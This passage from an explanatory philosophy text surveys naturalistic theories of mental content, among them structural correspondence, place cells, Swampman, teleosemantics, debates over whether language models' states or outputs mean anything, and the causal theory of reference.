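| 10 per second | 20 per second | 40 per second | Resulting order of the trees | Familiar relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 10 m | 20 m | 20, 10, 5 | Taller than |
| 5 m | 20 m | 10 m | 10, 20, 5 | None |
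| 10 m | 5 m | 20 m | 20, 5, 10 | None |
| 10 m | 20 m | 5 m | 5, 20, 10 | None |
| 20 m | 5 m | 10 m | 10, 5, 20 | None |
| 20 m | 10 m | 5 m | 5, 10, 20 | Shorter than |

Only the first pairing preserves the order of height. But every pairing preserves some relation, because a relation doesn't need a name. The relation preserved in the fourth row holds between the 5-metre tree and each of the others, and between the 20-metre tree and the 10-metre tree. We can define it by listing those three pairs. It may even be a familiar relation, "is younger than", if somebody planted the 10-metre tree first, the 20-metre tree next and the 5-metre tree last.

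The same trick works for any three things, such as three lamp-posts. We choose a pairing and then define H as whatever relation makes the match hold. So if we say only that *some* relation among the trees matches the relation among the rates, we have said little more than that there are three trees. The mathematician Max Newman raised this difficulty in 1928 for Bertrand Russell, who had argued that perception tells us little about the physical world beyond its structure. Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that similar worries have come up in various debates since.

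Shea illustrates the point with the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London. Under some mapping, the pebbles already corresponded to the towns, mountains and rivers of India, yet the British still surveyed the country. The survey gave them paper maps on which distance on the page, a relation people can easily see, matched distance on the ground, a relation the colonial government cared about.

One could reply that only natural relations, such as being taller, count. Shea thinks this restriction would be too strict and that we would need a principled reason for it. It also wouldn't settle whether Ana's cells are about the trees' heights or their ages, since height and age are both natural.

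### O'Brien's thermostat

O'Brien defends correspondence because of a puzzle about how thoughts cause behaviour. We normally assume that Ana walks to the oak because of what her thoughts are about. But on most theories, what they are about depends partly on things outside her head, such as what caused them or what they evolved to do. Her muscles respond only to what is happening inside her now, so it is hard to see how what her thoughts are about could affect what she does.

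O'Brien's answer uses one of Dretske's examples, a thermostat containing a strip made of two metals. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a circuit and the furnace lights. Dretske held that the strip has this job because it indicates the temperature. O'Brien distinguishes the fact that temperature changes cause changes in the strip from the fact that the strip's curvature varies with the temperature. If the strip warmed and cooled with the room but never changed shape, the room would still act on it, but it couldn't control the furnace. If its curvature varied with the temperature for some reason other than causation, the furnace would still come on at the right times. O'Brien concludes that the correspondence between curvature and temperature is what enables the thermostat to do its job.

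This does show that a bare causal link isn't enough. But suppose someone bends the strip with pliers in a warm room. Its curvature no longer matches the temperature, but the furnace still lights. The curvature closes the switch, and the match with the room only explains why closing it is usually a good idea. *Does Resemblance Really Matter?*, Anne-Kathrin Koch's commentary on O'Brien's paper, raises the related worry that he seems to promise an explanation in terms of the brain's own properties, yet resemblance is a relation to things outside the brain. So correspondence seems to explain why behaviour *succeeds*, but not how content causes movement.

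O'Brien also replies to the charge that matches are too easy to find. A state represents something only if it changes how the creature is disposed to behave, and the behaviour determines which set of things the states are about. The thermostat controls a furnace, so its strip is about the room's temperature and not about some other series of things with the same structure. The correspondence then determines which temperature each curvature stands for. This also answers Goodman's complaint that resemblance is symmetric and representation isn't, since the room's temperature doesn't guide any behaviour towards the strip.

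However, behaviour may have to settle more of what a thought is about than O'Brien suggests. Suppose that Ana's behaviour has settled that her three firing rates are about the heights of trees. The first and last rows of the table both match the rates to heights, one through "taller than" and the other through "shorter than". Nothing about the structure favours the first. We would have to look at whether the fastest rate makes Ana behave in a way that suits a tall tree or a short one, or at which tree causes that rate.

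### When does a brain use a correspondence?

Shea gives the most detailed account of what it takes to use a correspondence. His theory starts with outcomes that a creature produces robustly, meaning that it can reach them from different starting points or in different circumstances. Some process must also have stabilised these outcomes, much as selection gives a heart its function. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the creature alive. All three could have stabilised Ana's getting under a tree when it rains.

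A state's content then depends on the relation to the world that explains how the creature achieves such outcomes. Sometimes this relation is a correlation. T correlates with trees and, even more closely, with the retinal pattern P. But it is the tree that keeps Ana dry, and P helps to explain how she gets out of the rain only because P correlates with trees. Shea requires the explanation to be direct, so T should be about trees. Like Millikan, he can choose the tree over the more closely correlated pattern, but he doesn't need to identify a separate consumer for each representation.

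In other cases, the relation is a structural correspondence, and Shea places two conditions on it. Later processing in the brain has to respond systematically to the relation among the vehicles, and the relation among things in the world has to matter for the outcome. These conditions are his answer to the problem Newman raised. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and their colours will correspond to something, but no process in the brain responds to them. Most of the relations we can define by listing pairs of trees fail the second condition, because they make no difference to whether Ana stays dry.

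These conditions exclude some cases that seem to qualify. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so some relation among the calls matches "higher than". But a monkey responds to each call separately and never compares them. Shea also excludes the honeybee's dance, even though it has an orderly mapping rule, because a bee that follows one dance flies off without comparing it with others. On this view, the dance is about the food because of a correlation, not a structural correspondence.

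Shea suggests a rough test, which Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, applies to crickets. Some crickets escape from bats with the help of cells that respond to ultrasound. Suppose such a cell fires fifty times as fast with ultrasound as without it, and we change this to a hundred times while each state still occurs at the right moments. The cricket would escape just as often, so its brain doesn't use the relation between the two rates. Similarly, if each of Ana's three rates triggers its own response, it doesn't matter that one is twice another. The relation between the rates would matter if her brain subtracted one from another to find out how much taller one tree is.

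A creature could also use a match that arose by accident. Shea points out that someone who noticed that the line left by Putnam's ant looks like Churchill could use it to compare the distance between Churchill's eyes with the length of his nose. Brains might do something similar. Groups of neurons can settle by themselves into a repeating cycle of, say, ten steps, which happens to match ten stages in a plant's year. If an animal came to use the timing of the steps to work out when the next stage was due, the cycle would represent the plant's year, even though no plant had helped to produce it. This consequence is hard to reconcile with causal theories.

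### Place cells

The best-known evidence that brains use structural correspondences comes from rats. In the 1970s, John O'Keefe and his colleagues found cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain, that fire when a rat is in a particular place. Shea reproduces recordings of 32 of these place cells from a rat roaming a square arena. One cell fired when the rat was in the top right corner, another when it was halfway down the left side. Together, their firing accurately indicates where the rat is.

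Each cell correlates with its own place, but that doesn't yet amount to a map that the rat uses. The rat could learn to press a lever in one corner without relating that corner's cell to any other. The relation that matters is co-activation, in which cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. The cells' physical arrangement in the brain doesn't match the layout of the arena.

To see whether this relation does anything, researchers have recorded place cells in rats that were resting or asleep, when the rat's current position no longer drives the cells. The cells still fired, in sequences that corresponded to routes. Some sequences repeated routes the rat had already taken. Others came just before the rat moved and corresponded to the route it was about to take. Pfeiffer and Foster found in 2013 that the sequences led to places where the rat had found rewards before. Ólafsdóttir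 and colleagues reported in 2015 that sequences can also lead to a place where the rat has only seen food, so they aren't just replays of past successes.

In Shea's simplified account, the rat's brain runs through several sequences of cells that end at the food and picks the one that finishes soonest. If one sequence passes through eight cells and another through fourteen, the rat follows the first. It usually reaches the food sooner that way, because cells that activate each other stand for places that are close together. On Shea's theory, the co-activation of two cells therefore represents that two places are near each other. If the cells for two distant corners became linked by accident, their co-activation would misrepresent the corners as close, and the rat might take a long route as though it were a short cut.

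The recordings fit this account well, but they don't establish it. Sequences that come before a journey may be part of how the rat chooses its route, or they may just accompany a choice that another part of its brain has made. Shea himself asks us to suppose that the rat compares the lengths of the sequences. The most direct test would be to change the links between place cells without changing where each cell fires, and see whether the rat picks worse routes.

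If the account is right, it helps with the distality problem. Shea imagines a case in which co-activation matches differences in light across the arena more accurately than it matches distances. The cells would still represent distances, because distances explain directly why one route gets the rat to its food sooner. So a structure needn't represent whatever it matches most closely, whereas on many of the statistical theories a state represents whatever it correlates with most closely.

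### Language models

The same question arises for language models that learn only from text. Researchers have found that a model's internal states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, and its states for cities somewhat like their positions on the globe. Williams argues that this isn't enough to make the states about colours or cities, because the statistics of how people use the words may have the same structure, and the model may be using only that. Testing this would mean tightening or loosening the match with the world and the match with word statistics separately, to see which change affects the model's success more. What counts as success depends on training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. "Warsaw" would still be the right answer for a model trained only to predict the next word, but the wrong one for a model also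 trained to give true answers. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed a model's internal states away from a city's real coordinates, and the model became worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't compare this with the effect of disturbing the match with word statistics. Williams concludes that such models could in principle represent the world through structural correspondences, but that whether they do is still an open question.

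### Neander and the tree that nobody had met

Shea treats correlation and correspondence as two separate ways for a state to get its content. Neander combines correspondence with her basic causal rule that a sensory state represents what the system has the function of responding to. As Mendelovici and Bourget (2020) explain in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, some systems have the more specific function of responding to things by producing *analogues* of them, states whose similarities and differences mirror those among the things. In such a system, each state represents the thing whose place in the pattern matches its own.

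The addition helps explain how a state can represent something new. Suppose that Ana's ancestors met only trees of 5, 10 and 20 metres, and that selection favoured cells that responded to them at 10, 20 and 40 spikes per second. Ana now sees a 15-metre tree, and her cells fire 30 times a second. No ancestor's cells responded to a tree of that height, so the basic rule does not easily give this state a content. But 30 is halfway between 20 and 40, just as 15 is halfway between 10 and 20. If the cells' function is to mirror height, the new rate represents a height of 15 metres. Hume raised a similar question when he asked whether someone who had never seen a certain shade of blue could form an idea of it from the shades on either side.

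Mendelovici and Bourget object that the mirroring sometimes fails where we would most expect it to hold. Our experiences of red and violet are more like each other than either is like our experience of yellow. Neander takes colour experiences to represent the ways in which surfaces reflect light, but the ways for red and for violet are each closer to the one for yellow than they are to each other. So colour experiences aren't analogues of what they represent, and Neander has to fall back on the basic rule. But then the theory can't explain how we represent a colour that never occurred while our colour vision was evolving, such as a modern neon. Neander accepts the mismatch and calls Hume's missing shade "too far-fetched to worry us". That seems too quick, since neon colours actually exist.

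### What about T?

Heights and distances suit this approach because they come in degrees. T is a single state with no structure to match, so correspondence can help only if T belongs to a family of states. There is some evidence for such families. If we treat the firing rate of each cell as a dimension, every pattern of firing is a point in a space, and similar objects often produce patterns that are close together. Shea describes a 2014 study in which Charest and colleagues could predict the particular way a person judged objects to be similar from the arrangement of that person's own brain patterns. Ana's pattern for oaks may then be close to her pattern for birches and far from her pattern for lamp-posts.

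This shows something about how Ana sorts things, but it doesn't make any of her patterns be about trees. A plastic oak, a plastic birch and a plastic lamp-post can resemble and differ from one another much as the real ones do, so her patterns would match them nearly as well. Jacobson, in *Anxiety about the internal*, adds that similarity is a matter of degree, while thoughts are supposed to be true or false. A reader replied that similarity can at least make a representation more or less accurate, as a hobbyist's model aeroplane is more accurate than a toddler's blocky one. This reply works well for Ana's estimate of a tree's height, which can be a metre out. It is less convincing for her mistake in the fog, because taking a lamp-post for a tree is false, not slightly inaccurate.

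Matching structure therefore solves the first half of the similarity problem, since a brain state can be like something in the world without being green, tall or woody. It doesn't solve the second half, which is that likeness doesn't make one thing about another. Robert Cummins imagined a toy car that is steered through a maze by a pin running along a slot in a card. The car gets through because the bends in the slot match the bends in the maze. If there is an identical maze next door, the slot matches that one just as well, and we can say it guides the car through this maze only because the car is in this one. In the same way, matching structure can't settle which of two identical oaks Ana remembers. That still depends on which one she saw, or which one the memory leads her back to.

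## Which systems have states that are about anything?

Suppose a perfect copy of Ana came into being by chance this morning. The copy has never seen the oak by the gate or its twin in the next county, so nothing in her past determines which one she seems to remember. Most teleological theories imply that none of her states is about anything at all.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson made such cases famous in 1987 with a story that Peters (2014) retells in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*. Lightning strikes Davidson in a swamp and vaporises him. By coincidence, material in the swamp forms a molecule-for-molecule replica of him, without any god or machine copying him. This replica, Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson did, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers.

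### A creature without a past

Most defenders of teleosemantics derive functions from past selection. Swampman has no ancestors and hasn't learned anything, so his states have no functions and therefore no content. He has no beliefs about philosophy, doesn't want to get out of the swamp, and doesn't even see the trees around him.

The same chemical activity occurs in Swampman's head as in Davidson's, and it moves his legs and lips in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on these theories, he lacks states that are true or false, accurate or inaccurate, in the usual sense. If Ana's copy walks up to a lamp-post in the fog and says "That's a tree", she hasn't made a mistake, any more than a stone that rolls towards a lamp-post has.

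It is easy to accept that the copy can't remember the oak by the gate, since she never saw it. It is much harder to believe that she can't see an oak in front of her, or want to get under it when it rains.

Other theories have the same problem. Davidson raised it for his own theory, in which content depended on history but not on functions. Rupert's success rates are based mostly on what has actually caused T, and nothing has caused T in the copy.

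According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Shea accepts that a new Swampman's states have no settled content, but thinks they can acquire it as the Swampman learns from what happens to him. If Ana's copy keeps running under oaks in the rain and staying dry, T could soon come to be about trees. This makes it easier to accept that the copy's states have no settled content at first. But she might still run to an oak on Monday without any thought of it, then do exactly the same on Friday while thinking of it.

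### Could the intuition be wrong?

Neander suggested a reason we might feel sure that Swampman thinks even if he doesn't. In nature, nothing as intricately organised as an eye comes about without a process like natural selection. We are used to inferring functions from such organisation, and we keep doing so even in an imaginary case where the inference fails. The same habit could lead us to credit Swampman with thoughts.

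Millikan and Neander also compare thought with water. Water is H₂O, so water that isn't H₂O is impossible, although people in 1700, who didn't know this, could easily have imagined it. Similarly, if having a thought is having a state with a certain history, then a Swampman who thinks is impossible, however easily we can imagine one. The hidden nature of thought would then be its history and not its inner structure, but biology already has kinds like that. Being someone's offspring depends on history, so Ana's copy isn't the offspring of Ana's mother, and nobody finds that hard to accept.

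The comparison is weaker than it looks because a liquid that only looks like water differs from it inside, and a chemist could use that difference to explain why the two behave differently in some test. Swampman doesn't differ from Davidson inside, and we don't need to know his history to explain what he does next. A critic can therefore say that having thoughts is more like being magnetic, which depends on a thing's present makeup, than like being somebody's daughter, which depends on history. The case of water shows that a strong intuition about what is possible can be false, but we would still need independent reasons for believing teleosemantics before deciding that our intuition about Swampman is false.

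Consciousness makes the verdict harder to accept. Many philosophers think that what we experience at a given moment depends only on our physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red. It will then seem to him that there is something red, and this looks like a state that is about something. Dretske replied that experience depends on history too, but then Swampman might put his hand in a fire and feel no pain. Neander and Papineau hold instead that Swampman could be conscious without any of his states being about anything. But then he might feel pain from the fire without it being possible for it to seem to him that there was a fire.

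### Papineau and the first animal to represent anything

Papineau lets us keep the intuition. He takes teleosemantics to be a theory of what beliefs and desires are in the actual world, just as chemistry is a theory of what water is here. According to Peters, Papineau thinks a merely imagined Swampman can't refute the theory, any more than made-up molecules can refute chemistry. He grants that the theory would be false if there were many real Swampmen, but we could dismiss a few exceptions for the sake of a simple theory, as we might decide that rare molecules of heavy water aren't really water.

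Peters argues that some real animals, like Swampman, have had inner states with no history of selection. Suppose a mutation gives a primitive animal a new inner state, R. R occurs when some condition X holds nearby, and makes the animal do something that helps it survive. The animal lives longer than its rivals and passes R on to many offspring. In the offspring, R has a history of selection, though only one generation long, so it can be about X. In the mother, R has no such history, so it is about nothing. Yet the mother and her offspring do the same thing whenever X holds. If representation evolved, some animal must have been in the mother's position.

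Peters argues that even if new traits emerge gradually over many generations, there must still have been a first state with content, though it need only have differed very slightly from the states before it. Peters also denies that the mother is a lone exception. This seems right, since some individual must be the first to have each new innate state.

Even so, the mother is a less troubling case than Swampman. When a mutation first helps an animal, it is natural to call the effect a lucky accident, and to speak of a function only once selection has preserved it. Few people will have a firm opinion about whether a primitive animal's new state is about X, but Swampman writes philosophy papers, so it is hard to deny that he has thoughts. Peters's argument is more awkward for philosophers such as Dretske and Michael Tye, who also hold that conscious experience is a kind of representation. They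 may have to say that the offspring have an experience the mother lacked. Since mother and offspring behave alike, it is hard to see what the experience contributes to their behaviour.

Peter Schulte has a more basic objection to Papineau. Teleosemantics is meant to explain what it is for a state to be about something. If Swampman could have thoughts without any history of selection, then being about something can't simply consist in having such a history. At most, Papineau has identified the states that play the part of thoughts in our world. He hasn't explained what those states have in common with Swampman's that makes all of them thoughts. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue that they have a causal role in common, and that Papineau's view therefore turns into a form of functionalism.

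### Functions that don't depend on history

Another way to give Swampman thoughts is to change the account of functions. On Bence Nanay's theory, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Nanay applies this to the states that guide action most directly. Such a state represents a condition if carrying the information that the condition holds would contribute to fitness. If T carried information about trees, it would help Ana's copy find shelter, so T can be about trees from the moment she appears. The theory also allows for failure, because a trait may not be doing what would contribute to fitness.

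Artiga and Justin Garson are among the critics of this account, and Artiga argues that it isn't really about functions. An obvious difficulty is that it would also help the copy if T carried information about many other things, such as falling branches or approaching lightning, but T isn't about those. To rule these out, Nanay has to consider only possibilities close to the actual situation, in which T still responds to roughly what it responds to now. The account then needs a measure of closeness that doesn't mention what T is about, and Fodor's theory had trouble with the same requirement.

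Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, which include survival, development, reproduction and helping relatives. On his account, a sensory state represents a condition if the system that produces the state has the function of making it carry information about that condition, and the state can guide behaviour with respect to the condition.

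Whether a contribution is "regular" depends on which population we consider. Suppose we consider only people alive today. If a disease then damaged nearly everyone's eyes, eyes would no longer regularly help anyone, and we would have to say that they had lost their function instead of failing to perform it. Piccinini can avoid this by letting the population extend into the past. But then function depends partly on history again, and it isn't clear why Ana's copy, who has no ancestors, should belong to the population. If resembling its members is enough, she can have thoughts, but a creature that came together by chance and resembled nothing else could not.

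### Do bacteria and plants represent anything?

Tyler Burge objects that teleosemantics attributes representations to far too many systems. On Millikan's theory, the bacteria that swim along the Earth's magnetic field have states about where the oxygen-free mud is. Her theory arguably implies that every living thing represents something. Shea's is more restrictive, because it requires an organism to produce an outcome in response to more than one kind of input. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify. If it also closes them when the light changes, it barely meets this requirement. It is hard to believe that a second trigger could make such a difference.

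Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that we should attribute representations only where they help explain something in a distinctively psychological way. A bacterium swims along the magnetic field because its magnets line up with the field, and it has magnets because following the field took its ancestors to the mud. Adding that the bacterium represents the mud doesn't seem to explain anything further.

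On Burge's view, an organism starts to represent things when its senses have perceptual constancies. A constancy mechanism separates what is due to an object from what is due to the conditions in which the organism perceives it. As Ana walks towards the oak, from 80 metres away to 40, its image on her retina roughly doubles in height, but the oak doesn't seem to grow, because her visual system allows for the distance. Other mechanisms keep the leaves looking much the same colour at noon and in the evening, although the light reaching her eyes has changed. The bacterium has no such mechanism. Its magnets respond to the local field, whether it comes from the Earth or from a bar magnet.

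Artiga accepts that very simple organisms have representations and argues that Burge's objection begs the question, because bacteria are bound to fail the test if only psychological explanations count. A defender of bacterial representation can point out that swimming towards a bar magnet is a failure of some kind, and that a description of only the bacterium's own magnets and the field leaves this out. But we could also describe the failure as the bacterium's magnets not performing their function. Hearts can fail in that way too, and nobody thinks they are about anything. Artiga therefore needs to show that talk of content adds something to talk of functions, and he argues separately that it does.

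Schulte answers by adding Burge's boundary to teleosemantics. A sensory state is then a representation only if the system that produces it has a constancy mechanism, and other representations depend on sensory ones. This excludes plants and bacteria by Burge's own standard. Toads, which respond to the real size of their prey, would qualify. The proposal depends on describing constancy without mentioning content. It would be circular to say that Ana's visual system keeps *representing* the oak as the same height, but we can probably say that the system's output stays the same while the retinal image changes.

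The table compares Schulte's proposal with those of Millikan and Shea. It assumes that the plants meet Shea's other conditions.

| System | Millikan | Shea | Schulte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plant that closes its flowers in response to temperature only | Arguably represents | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| A plant that also closes them in response to light | Arguably represents | Just represents | Doesn't |
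| A toad that allows for the distance of its prey | Represents | Represents | Represents |
| Ana's copy, when she first appears | Doesn't | Not yet | Doesn't |

Patrick Butlin thinks constancy is too strict a requirement. He instead requires the consumer, the system that uses a state, to have different processes for generating behaviour and for coordinating it with the surroundings. A creature with simple senses could then represent things if it used its sensory states in this way. Whether a system meets this requirement depends on what counts as a separate process. A magnetic bacterium's flagella drive it forward while its magnets steer it, and Butlin would need to explain why this division doesn't qualify.

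Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, doubts that any of the leading theories can explain how a physical system first comes to have representations. Wu is interested in states that stand for something, that a system uses in ways that depend on what they are about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards. Wu argues that the theories assume a system already organised to use such states. During Dretske's learning period, for example, a state can acquire its function only in a creature already equipped to use it.

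A defender can reply that producers and consumers are physical mechanisms, and that selection can fit them together before any state has content. Wu's requirement that the error be an error for the system itself is harder to meet. When a bacterium follows a bar magnet and dies, nothing in it registers the error, whereas Ana gets wet when she shelters under a lamp-post and can learn from the mistake.

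### Language models

A language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, and has no ancestors that survived by recognising trees. Unlike Swampman, it has a relevant past. People wrote the text, often about trees they had seen, and training preserved the settings that made the model's predictions accurate. Philosophers disagree about which parts of this past matter. Some ask whether a model's words are about anything, and others ask whether its internal states are. The word "tree" on a screen could have derived content, as a road sign does, even if nothing inside the model were about trees.

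Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2021 that having the right causes is enough for a word to refer to something. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) illustrates the view with a person who reads about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano and keeps a mental file under his name. The name refers to the main causal source of the information in the file, even if much of that information is false. Similarly, a language model's word can refer to the main causal source of the relevant information in its training. Cappelen and Dever have to assume that reference doesn't require intentions, and that training leaves a model with something like a file about a single thing.

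Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject both assumptions. They imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". What she says seems false, even if everyone else thinks she means the cricket bat, so her intention helps to determine what her word means. They argue that models have no such intentions, because models learn only which fragments of text tend to go together. They conclude that a model's outputs are meaningless, though readers give them a meaning, as they might give one to words that an ant had traced in sand. They also say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way for both kinds of bat. This part of their argument is weaker, because a model starts with the same numbers for both but then adjusts them to the surrounding words.

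Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that words get their meaning on each occasion from the attitudes of whoever produces them. Stone and Stojnić (2026) deny this in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They hold that social conventions can give a chatbot's sentence its ordinary meaning even if the chatbot has no mind, and that we rely on this meaning when we call the sentence false.

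Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply teleosemantics to the internal states of language models. To be about something in the world, a state must carry information about it, perhaps through a long chain of writers and readers, and training must have selected the state for carrying that information. They think further training for factual accuracy can meet the second condition, because success then depends on how the world is. They have to assume that training can confer functions as evolution does.

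*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) instead bases a component's function on what it contributes to the purposes people use the system for. On this view, minerals in Roman concrete had the function of making it resist seawater, although no Roman knew about them. But if a state's content depends on users' purposes, that content is derived, like a fuel gauge's.

Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026), applies a theory like Millikan's to the lists of numbers that stand for words in some language programs. Mallory concludes that these lists both describe the contexts in which words appear and give instructions, as some of Millikan's simple signals do. The list for "oak" would then be about where people use the word "oak", not about oaks. This account also has to hold that the process that produces the lists gives them functions. It needn't conflict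 with Coelho Mollo and Millière's, because a state that training selected for predicting words may be about words even if further training makes other states about trees.

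## How can we think about kinds we cannot recognise and things that never affect us?

A language model's states can carry information about oaks only through a long chain of writers and readers, and people often depend on such chains too. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his idea of an elm was the same as his idea of a beech. Yet his word "elm" referred to elms and "beech" to beeches, and if he had pointed at a beech and said "That's an elm", he would have been wrong.

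Suppose Ana can't tell elms from beeches, but has a mental state E for elms and another, B, for beeches. Elms don't cause E any more reliably than beeches do, so her own encounters with trees can't explain why E is about elms. Matching structure can't explain it either if she believes the same things about both.

### Experts and samples

According to Putnam, speakers divide up the work of using a language. Most people who buy gold rings can't test for gold, but they use the word alongside people who can. Similarly, Ana's word "elm" refers to elms because botanists in her community can identify them.

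The experts needn't know what makes something an elm, because samples can determine that. On Putnam's view, "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff we call water, even if nobody yet knows what makes it the same. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes contain XYZ, a liquid that looks like water. Nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart in 1750, but Putnam held that "water" referred to H₂O when an Earthling used it and to XYZ when the Earthling's double on Twin Earth did. So what is in a speaker's head doesn't determine what a word refers to.

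The doubles can't be exact copies, since human bodies are mostly water. Putnam's version with trees avoids this problem. Elms and beeches grow on both planets, but people on Twin Earth call beeches "elms" and elms "beeches". Ana's double could match her molecule for molecule, and the double's word "elm" would still refer to beeches.

Putnam's conclusion was about words, and it takes a further step to apply it to thoughts. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, give two reasons to think thoughts also have narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the thinker. The contents of our thoughts seem to stay the same when our surroundings change, and we seem to be aware of them directly. People often don't know what a word means, but it is odd to suppose that Ana doesn't know what she is thinking. One answer is that Ana can know she is thinking about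 elms without knowing how elms differ from beeches. When she reports the thought, she uses E again, so her report is about elms if the thought was. Narrow content also wouldn't explain why E and B are about different trees, if everything inside her works the same way for both.

### Names and the people who pass them on

Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Somebody names a thing, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist or something of the sort can still refer to him, because the name reached them through a chain that leads back to Feynman. In the same way, Ana can think about the Royal Oak, in which the future Charles II hid in 1651, although the tree died long before she was born.

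A chain isn't enough by itself, because someone might hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to a pet aardvark. Kripke therefore required each new user to intend to refer to the same thing as the person they learned the name from. Gareth Evans replied in 1973 that reference can shift even then. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island while trying to follow existing usage. The Royal Oak's name could shift too, since visitors today see a descendant of the original tree.

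With these additions, a theory of perception need no longer require that Ana has met a thing or could recognise it. But an intention to use a word as others do is already about something, and Kripke didn't claim to explain reference without such intentions. Rupert (2008), in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, notes that neither Putnam nor Tyler Burge, who also stressed social factors, offered a naturalistic account of mental content. Rupert suggests that beliefs and teaching can be links in the causal chain between elms and E without being part of E's content. Fodor had proposed something similar in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), comparing experts to instruments. Just as an astronomer uses a telescope to keep her thoughts correlated with the stars, Ana can use a botanist to keep E correlated with elms. Ana's thoughts about botanists then don't affect what E is about.

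This avoids the circularity but brings back the distality problem, because the botanist's remark is a nearer cause of E than the elm is. Teleosemantics may do better, because relying on botanists helps Ana get elm wood only when they are right about the trees.

Borrowing content from other people also has to stop somewhere. If everyone's word "elm" referred to elms only because someone else's did, nobody's would. Some people must have had more direct contact with elms, though they needn't be alive now. In *Covariance II*, Cummins imagines a tribe that needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that perhaps no one has seen one for generations. A girl named Broomhilda learns to catch them by practising on shrews. She couldn't recognise a mouse, but she knows that mice work in the potion and shrews don't. Cummins thinks her concept is plainly about mice. He uses the case against Fodor's asymmetric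 dependence, because the tribe trained her on shrews only for the sake of mice, while she learned about mice only through shrews. Fodor can reply that only the present links matter. But if Broomhilda responds to mice and shrews in exactly the same way, her concept is tied to mice by the potion and by people who dealt with mice long ago, not by her present responses.

### This oak, oaks or trees?

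Even direct contact with an object doesn't fully determine what a thought is about. When Ana, as a toddler, first forms a thought about the oak by the gate, the object that causes it is this particular oak, but it is also an oak and a tree, so we can't tell from the cause which of these the thought is about. The same problem arises when a botanist points at a specimen to name a kind, because the specimen is an elm, a tree and a plant.

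Philosophers call this the *qua* problem, from the Latin for "as". Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny argued in 1987 that the thinker usually has to single out one of the object's properties, for instance by intending to name it as an oak. Botanists may do this, but it can't explain a child's first concepts, because the intention already has content.

Another approach is to look at what else causes the thought. If birches also cause it, "tree" describes its subject better than "oak" does. But an identical oak in the next county would also cause Ana's thought about this oak, and we don't want to say the thought is about both. Fodor's theory has a further difficulty because it relies on laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that laws relate properties, so no law connects a state with one particular thing.

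Millikan's account of what concepts are for seems more helpful. She argues in *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends* that they are for reidentifying things, so that we can build up and use knowledge and skills. Suppose Ana discovers that the oak by the gate has a hollow where she can hide things. This is useful to remember when she returns to that oak, but it would mislead her about other oaks. She can carry over the lesson that oaks drop acorns to any oak but not to a birch, and the lesson that wood burns to any tree. So a state's content could depend on which of these lessons it has the function of carrying over. A toddler who has learned none of them may have a thought that isn't yet definitely about this oak, oaks in general or trees in general.

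### Unicorns and the planet Vulcan

Unicorns don't exist, so they can't cause our thoughts about them. The quickest reply is that causal theories state only a sufficient condition for a thought's content, so thoughts about unicorns can get their content in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply *ad hoc*. A unicorn would be a physical thing, like a horse, so there is no obvious reason to exempt thoughts about unicorns from the causal account.

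A theory based on laws could hold that unicorns would cause Ana's unicorn thought if they existed. A law can link properties that nothing has, much as a bridge can be too weak for a lorry that nobody has built. But the law presumably holds in Ana's case because she knows a unicorn is supposed to look like a horse with a horn, and so would recognise one. It is therefore better to reply that her concept combines simpler ones, for horses, horns and having, and that a causal theory applies to those.

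Kripke raised a difficulty for this reply too. He thought that finding fossils of horned horses unconnected to the legend wouldn't show that unicorns once existed. If he is right, Ana's concept of a unicorn isn't just the concept of a horse with a horn. But it could include the idea of being the animal in the legend, and legends do affect people.

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, closer to the sun than Mercury, to explain why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. No such planet exists, and Einstein explained the shift in 1915 with general relativity. An appeal to laws fails here because Vulcan was supposed to be a single object. We can still say that Le Verrier's thought combined simpler concepts, roughly "the planet inside Mercury's orbit that disturbs it".

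But in 1846 Le Verrier had used the same kind of reasoning to predict Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, before anyone had identified Neptune through a telescope. If a description gave his Vulcan thought its content, then a description seems to have done the same for his Neptune thought, and his causal link with Neptune seems to have played no part. A causal theorist can answer that both thoughts began with a description, but only the Neptune thought also became a thought about a particular planet, because Neptune was affecting Le Verrier by way of Uranus. Le Verrier himself couldn't have noticed this difference.

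### Tomorrow and thoughts about themselves

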